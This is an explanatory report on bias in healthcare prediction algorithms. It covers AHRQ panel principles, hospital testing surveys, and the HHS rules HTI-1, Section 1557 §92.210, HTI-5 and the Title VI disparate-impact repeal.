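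To help choose between definitions, Chin and colleagues recommend judging algorithms by distributive justice, the fair distribution of health outcomes and resources, and optimising for that rather than for a technical measure. For the nurse-visit score, that would mean asking who stays well and who gets the visits. They do not settle how many extra illnesses in one group would be acceptable to prevent some in the other, or what to do if the fairest division of visits does not prevent the most illness. In *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias on Disparities*, a slide presentation of the panel's work, Chin writes that there is "no cookie cutter solution" and that the answer has to fit each use.

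That is a reasonable position for a set of general principles, but a hospital still needs a way to decide. *Development and preliminary testing of Health Equity Across the AI Lifecycle (HEAAL)*, published in 2024, describes one. The hospital first consults research, staff and patient community members about existing inequities, and looks for them in its own records. It still has to make a value judgement, but must do so openly by setting an objective for the new tool, anywhere from keeping a gap at its present size to reducing it significantly. It then picks the fairness measures that suit that objective.

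Summaries can easily omit the trade-offs. *Evolving Perspectives on Healthcare Algorithmic and Artificial Intelligence Bias* (Colón-Rodríguez, 2024), a post for the HHS Office of Minority Health by one of the paper's authors, compares this principle to a referee and says regular check-ups ensure that "the technology treats everyone equally". Checking the nurse-visit score this way would first require knowing which kind of equality to enforce.

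### Explanations, human judgement and small hospitals

Making an algorithm more transparent can also make it less accurate. The panel wants algorithms to be easy to explain and interpret, but its paper quotes an HHS handbook's warning that complex models may perform well and be harder to explain. If a simpler nurse-visit score found 75% of the patients who would fall ill instead of 80%, it would miss ten more people in group A. Chin and colleagues do not say when such a loss would be too great. The conflict is limited, though, because a company can publish a profile of its training data and its error rates for each group even if nobody can fully interpret the model.

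Chin's slides also list the difficulty of conveying probabilities to patients and of explaining whether an algorithm is valid for a particular person. They compare this with informed consent, where what the law requires differs from what a patient actually understands.

The panel's insistence on human judgement may protect patients less than it seems to. Doctors did little to offset the bias in the care-management software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied. A hospital would need to check whether its clinicians correct an algorithm's errors, and in which direction.

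Validation before deployment may be the hardest requirement for a small hospital to meet. Chin and colleagues say that institutions with few resources should have support, but they do not say who should provide it. Money and expertise would solve only part of the problem, because a small hospital has few cases to test. If a rural hospital discharges 50 patients from group B in a year and five of them fall ill, a score that flags four of the five has a sensitivity of 80%, and one more miss would lower it to 60%. A local test with so few cases could not reliably distinguish a good score from a mediocre one. Several hospitals could pool their records, but each would then learn less about its own patients.

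A strict rule could also work against another of the panel's aims, that a "digital divide" should not keep patients from the benefits of algorithms. If a hospital could not validate a useful score, its patients would have to go without it.

### What hospitals have done since

Chin and colleagues cited one academic medical centre that had published a system of checkpoints and oversight for its prediction models, but acknowledged that such arrangements were rare. Testing has since become more common. Huang, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Machine Learning in US Hospital Electronic Health Record Systems*, analysed American Hospital Association surveys of 2,562 hospitals. Among hospitals using machine learning, the share that checked models for bias rose from 45% in 2023 to 56.9% in 2024, and the share that checked accuracy rose from 62.6% to 70.7%. In 2024, 58.1% monitored models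 after introducing them.

A federal brief from ASTP, the name ONC adopted in 2024, gives a more favorable picture of the same year, also using the association's survey data. Among hospitals using predictive AI, 74% checked it for bias, 82% checked its accuracy and 79% monitored it after introduction, according to Healthcare Dive's report on the brief. The gap may come from how each team counted. Hospitals answering the survey report what proportion of their tools they have evaluated, according to *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals*, and Huang and colleagues describe their accuracy figure as covering hospitals that evaluated all or most of their models. A hospital that tested only a few would count under a looser definition.

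Hospitals reported these results themselves, and a "yes" could mean a thorough audit or a brief look at a vendor's figures. The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) acknowledges that evaluations vary in depth. The rise cannot be credited to the panel, since hospitals had other reasons to test their tools, including new federal rules. The questions about testing do not show whether hospitals tell patients about algorithms or compensate anyone harmed by them.

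Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024, which bears directly on the panel's call for inventories. These hospitals would struggle to obtain a profile of the training data or to know whom to contact when a score is wrong. Most hospitals used models from the company that supplied their health records system, so vendors hold much of the information the panel wants disclosed.

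Later evidence supports the worry about small hospitals. Huang and colleagues found machine learning in 94.4% of hospitals with at least 400 beds and 65.0% of those with fewer than 100. A study by Paige Nong and colleagues in *Health Affairs* in January 2025 looked at hospitals that use predictive tools. It found that local testing for accuracy and bias was more common at those that had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or had built their own models, Healthcare Dive reported. Nong's team suggested several reasons why other hospitals might not test, including cost, lack of technical capacity, the absence of any financial incentive and a belief that nobody requires it, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*.

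*Artificial Intelligence Governance in Health Systems*, a systematic review published in June 2026, found ethical principles or values in 17 of 19 governance frameworks, though the frameworks differed in how they built those principles into governance. *Operationalizing fair AI in healthcare*, a scoping review from October 2026, makes further recommendations on fairness and concludes that researchers still need to test whether these recommendations are workable in real healthcare settings.

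## HHS rules on algorithms and discrimination, 2023–2026

AHRQ funds research and cannot regulate hospitals or software companies, so the panel's principles were only advice. Two other HHS offices can write binding rules, and each issued one on healthcare algorithms between December 2023 and May 2024. ONC sets the certification rules for electronic health record software. The Office for Civil Rights (OCR) enforces Section 1557, the part of the Affordable Care Act that bans discrimination in health programmes receiving federal money. In 2026 HHS decided to repeal the main algorithm requirements of ONC's rule, and it gave up the legal theory best suited to challenging unintended racial bias under OCR's rule.

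### HTI-1 and the model card

HHS (2023) announced the final version of ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule, known as HTI-1, on 13 December 2023. The rule bound companies that sell certified health-record software. Certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals and 78% of office-based physicians use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024).

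The rule's strictest requirements applied to predictive tools, which learn relationships from training data and use them to produce a prediction, classification or recommendation. From January 2025, a company that supplied such a tool in its certified software had to give users access to 31 "source attributes", which together formed the tool's model card. Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026) summarises them: who built and funded the tool, its intended use and patients, its known risks, its training data, how well it performs, and how the developer would maintain and monitor it. The card also had to show whether the tool used demographic data or social determinants of health, such as housing and income. According to HIMSS's *HTI-1 Final Rule Fact Sheet* (2024), users had to have access to a plain-language description on the screen or through a link.

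If a health-record company had supplied the nurse-visit score described earlier, the hospital could have learned from its card whether race was an input, how the company had tried to make the score fair, and how fair it was in tests. But HTI-1 set no minimum for accuracy or fairness, so a company could keep its certification even if it disclosed a large gap between groups or stated that nobody had tested the score on outside data.

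HTI-1 also required developers to analyse the risks of each predictive tool they supplied, including the risk of unfairness, take steps to reduce those risks, and publish a summary of their risk-management practices. Both requirements covered only tools that the developer supplied as part of its certified software. A hospital that bought a score from a separate firm might have received no card.

### Section 1557 and the users of algorithms

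OCR's rule, published on 6 May 2024, covers algorithms in a short provision, 45 CFR 92.210. The provision applies to hospitals, clinics, insurers and other organisations that use algorithms and receive federal money. It applies to developers only if they are themselves subject to Section 1557.

The provision covers any tool, automated or not, that supports clinical decisions. In the explanation printed with the rule, HHS's examples include AI systems, a paper flowchart for rationing care in a crisis, the race-adjusted eGFR equation and insurers' software for approving treatment. The provision does not cover billing, scheduling or staffing tools that are unrelated to clinical decisions. In *1557 Final Rule Protects Against Bias in Health Care Algorithms*, the National Health Law Program, an advocacy group, welcomed the provision as a strong step but noted that many tools used in health care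 do not meet its definition.

The provision has three parts:

- **(a)** An organisation must not discriminate by race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability through its use of these tools.
- **(b)** It must make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose input variables measure any of those traits.
- **(c)** For each tool identified under (b), it must make reasonable efforts to mitigate the risk of discrimination.

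The rule took effect on 5 July 2024, but organisations had another 300 days to comply with (b) and (c), until 1 May 2025.

HHS said that when judging whether an organisation had made reasonable efforts to identify tools, it might consider the organisation's size and resources, whether the organisation used the tool as the developer intended, what the developer had told it about possible discrimination, and whether it had a process for evaluating tools. A large hospital with an IT department and a health equity officer would have to do more than a small clinic. This partly addresses the panel's concern about institutions with few resources, though it only lowers what HHS expects of them and gives them no help.

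HHS declined to require any particular form of mitigation. A hospital using the race-adjusted eGFR equation could switch to the version without race. If a tool used age, the hospital might only need to show that age is clinically relevant, but HHS would scrutinize the use of race more closely.

The main weakness of 92.210 is that the duty to identify tools depends on their inputs, not their effects. The SOFA score has no race variable, so a hospital would not have to identify it on racial grounds, although the AHRQ review found some of its strongest evidence of potential harm in plans that ration care by that score. The care-management software, the best-known case of hidden racial bias, also left out race, and a hospital would have to identify it only because it used age and sex. The hospital could then have to deal with the software's racial bias under (c), which is not limited to the traits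 that made the hospital identify the tool.

HHS drew the line there because many variables track race indirectly. The general ban in (a) still applies to them. HHS also wrote that if an organisation knows, or should know, that a tool could discriminate, it should check public sources or ask the developer about it.

### What the rules took from the review and the panel

The clearest evidence of the review and panel's influence is in the preamble to the Section 1557 rule, its non-binding introduction. There HHS names the AHRQ review as one source hospitals can use to learn that an algorithm may discriminate. This gives the review a modest practical role, because a hospital would find it harder to claim it didn't know about a risk that HHS itself had published. HHS also cites Chin and colleagues when it encourages voluntary steps beyond the rule's requirements, and lists the announcement of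 the panel's principles among signs of the department's attention to the problem.

None of these citations explains the wording of 92.210. HHS proposed the ban in 2022, before either publication appeared. It added the duties to identify tools and mitigate risk after public commenters asked for clearer instructions and a mitigation requirement.

Much of the resemblance between the rule and AHRQ's work probably comes from shared sources. HHS cites the study by Obermeyer and colleagues and the article on race correction that the four lawmakers had used. Its list of suspect tools includes those for kidney stones, vaginal birth after a caesarean and lung function, which the lawmakers had also given as examples.

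The panel had even less opportunity to shape HTI-1. ONC published its proposal on 18 April 2023, almost a month before the panel took comments on its draft principles, and finalised the rule two days before the panel's paper came out. The panel could have influenced the rule only through its March meeting or its drafts. Chin and colleagues cited ONC's proposal when they called for model cards, so on that point ONC influenced the panel. ONC could have consulted AHRQ's draft review, which was open for comment in early 2023.

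ONC also helped to recruit the panel, and ONC staff were among the review's technical advisers. OCR and ONC worked closely together on their two rules. These contacts made it possible for ideas to pass between the projects, but they do not show that the review or the panel changed either rule.

Set against the panel's five principles, the two rules made some of its advice binding:

| Principle | What the rules required | What they left out |
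|---|---|---|
| Equity in every phase | Developers had to manage the risk of unfairness; users must make reasonable efforts to mitigate discrimination | Making equity an aim when choosing what to predict |
| Transparency | 31 source attributes for software users and public summaries of risk management | Telling patients that an algorithm affected their care |
| Community engagement | Nothing | Involving patients in design or oversight |
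| Fairness trade-offs | Developers had to disclose how they pursued and measured fairness | Choosing a definition of fairness or justifying the choice |
| Accountability | OCR can investigate, and HHS can ultimately cut off federal money | Compensation for patients or a set procedure for withdrawing a tool |

HHS deliberately did not require notice to patients. Many members of the public had asked for it, arguing that patients could not otherwise know whether anyone had violated the rule. HHS replied that hospitals may change their tools often, that notices would be costly, and that developers may not share details of their training data. It called disclosure to patients a best practice. OCR's rule relied partly on ONC's HTI-1 rule, which HHS said would give hospitals much of the information. HHS also expected hospitals to use HTI-1's source attributes to find tools that measure race.

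### HTI-5 and the end of the model card

ONC finalised HTI-5 on 26 October 2026 and published it in the Federal Register two days later. ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* (2026) sets the effective date at 60 days after publication. That day is a Sunday, so the rule takes effect on Monday, 28 December. Three of its instructions for amending the regulations take effect on 1 January 2027.

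HTI-5 removes 14 of the certification programme's 60 criteria and revises seven, according to Nonalgorithmic. The rule ends the requirements to provide source attributes and manage risk. Landi (2026), in *HHS finalizes rule to ease health IT certification requirements*, reported that ONC had scaled the rule back considerably from its December 2025 proposal, but the repeal of the model card remained. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, puts the projected savings at $1.55 billion. That figure covers the whole rule, so it does not show what the model cards cost.

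ONC presented HTI-5 as a way to reduce the burden on developers and bring more competitors into the market. It argued that clinicians rarely opened the model cards, that compliance was expensive, and that other rules already covered safety and discrimination. Critics replied that the cards' real readers were the hospital governance teams that decide which tools to buy and how to monitor them.

The critics have the stronger argument about readership. A doctor treating a patient has little time to study a tool's training data, and little reason to if the hospital has already done so. A committee that reads a card before buying a tool can affect the care of every patient the tool scores, so counting how often clinicians open the cards would miss much of their value. It would still matter if governance teams also seldom used the cards. The 2024 hospital surveys came before the requirement, so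 they cannot show how often these teams use them. The surveys do show a need for the information, since some hospitals did not know who had developed their models, and the developer's name was one of the source attributes.

One of ONC's reasons for withdrawing its transparency requirements, that other rules cover discrimination, is weaker. The Food and Drug Administration reviews software that counts as a medical device, but much of the software that supports clinical decisions does not. The main HHS rule on discrimination by algorithms, 92.210, relied on the requirements that ONC has now withdrawn.

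The repeal may also make 92.210 less demanding. One of OCR's tests is whether the developer told the hospital about a tool's inputs or its potential to discriminate. A hospital that receives no such information can more easily argue that it made reasonable efforts and still missed the problem. Hospitals can ask for model cards in their contracts, and developers may keep providing them, but a small hospital has less bargaining power than a large chain.

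The software industry broadly welcomed HTI-5. The EHR Association (2026), which represents developers of health-record software, expected several changes to help developers and health care providers. The association was still evaluating the rule, and its statement did not mention model cards.

### The end of disparate impact under Title VI

HHS had already made a larger change to civil rights enforcement on 23 July 2026, when it announced a final rule ending disparate impact liability under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act of 1964. Title VI bans discrimination by race, colour or national origin in federally funded programmes. For decades, HHS's Title VI regulations had also recognised disparate impact, under which a neutral practice can be discriminatory because of its unequal effects, without proof of intent. The new rule took effect immediately, and HHS issued it without first inviting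 public comment, according to LeadingAge's *HHS Eliminates Disparate Impact Provisions from Title VI Regulations*.

HHS argued that Title VI bans only intentional discrimination and that its own regulations had therefore gone further than the law allows. It cited Supreme Court precedent, an executive order, and a similar rule that the Department of Justice (2025) had issued in December. The central precedent is *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), in which the Court treated Title VI as a ban on intentional discrimination alone and held that private individuals cannot sue to enforce disparate-impact regulations. The Court did not decide whether agencies could issue such regulations, so the case supports HHS's reading of the statute but did not require the repeal.

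HHS also objected that, in practice, the old rules encouraged organisations to make decisions by race to look compliant. Paula Stannard, the director of OCR, said HHS would not press hospitals and others to "sort people by race to satisfy a statistic". A hospital could do this with an algorithm, for example by lowering the nurse-visit score's cut-off for one racial group so that the same share of each group is flagged. But a hospital can often reduce unequal effects without using race. Obermeyer and colleagues did so by changing what the care-management software predicted.

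In response to the Justice Department's rule, NHeLP said that removing these protections creates a "profound enforcement gap" and makes discriminatory effects in health care harder to identify, prevent and remedy. It also objected that the public had no chance to comment. Under *Sandoval*, patients could not sue under the disparate-impact regulations, so enforcement depended on the agencies that have now repealed them.

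Crisis plans that ration intensive care by SOFA score show what has changed. Take the widely used plan that, by Miller and colleagues' estimate, would wrongly give some Black patients lower priority. Under the old regulations, an investigation could have gone as follows:

1. OCR would show that the plan, though neutral on its face, put Black patients at a disadvantage.
2. The hospital would have to justify it, perhaps by arguing that the score helps to save the most lives.
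3. OCR could still find a violation if another plan would serve that purpose with less harm. It might point to the plans with broader top tiers, which would misplace fewer Black patients.

OCR now has to show that a hospital intended to discriminate. HHS says it will still consider statistical disparities as evidence of intent, but few hospitals adopt a risk score in order to harm a racial group. Even a hospital that learned of a racial disparity in its score and kept using it would not necessarily be liable. In *Personnel Administrator v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case, the Supreme Court held that intent means acting because of a harmful effect on a group, not merely in spite of it.

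By contrast, an algorithm that openly uses race treats patients differently by race on its face. Some remedies in the AHRQ review do the same, such as a lower threshold for Black patients in the opioid-misuse program. A focus on intent could therefore make a hospital more wary of a race-based correction than of the biased but race-neutral algorithm it was meant to fix. The review found that including race was sometimes associated with smaller disparities, so this caution could lead hospitals to reject some useful tools along with harmful ones. Changing the prediction target or collecting better data carries less legal risk.

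### What remains of 92.210 and of AHRQ

Section 92.210, the provision on algorithms, is still in the regulations. In *Tennessee v. Kennedy*, a federal court struck down parts of the 2024 rule that dealt with gender identity, but not this provision. In June 2026, HHS told the organisations it regulates that the rule's core protections remained in effect.

The Section 1557 rule's force against racial bias is now uncertain. The rule takes its specific prohibitions on race discrimination from HHS's Title VI regulations, so a change to those regulations also applies to it. A patient's lawyer could argue that 92.210(c) applies independently of the Title VI regulations, since it requires hospitals to mitigate a "risk of discrimination" and does not mention intent. But if race discrimination now means only intentional discrimination, hospitals have much less to mitigate. HHS's announcement of the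 Title VI change does not mention Section 1557. The change does not directly affect disability or age claims, which fall outside Title VI.

No well-known enforcement case shows how OCR reads 92.210. During the COVID-19 pandemic, before the provision existed, OCR's investigations and technical assistance led six states to revise their plans for rationing care, according to HHS. OCR still uses Section 1557 for other purposes. In September 2026, HHS (2026) announced that it had found violations of Section 1557 and Title VI in admissions at Duke University's medical school.

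AHRQ's future is also in doubt. In March 2025 HHS announced that it would merge the agency with the department's planning and evaluation office to form a new Office of Strategy, though it is unclear how far the merger has gone. The reorganisation does not change section 92.210, which AHRQ never enforced. It matters more for the evidence review, whose latest search ended in September 2023, because AHRQ would normally have commissioned an update.
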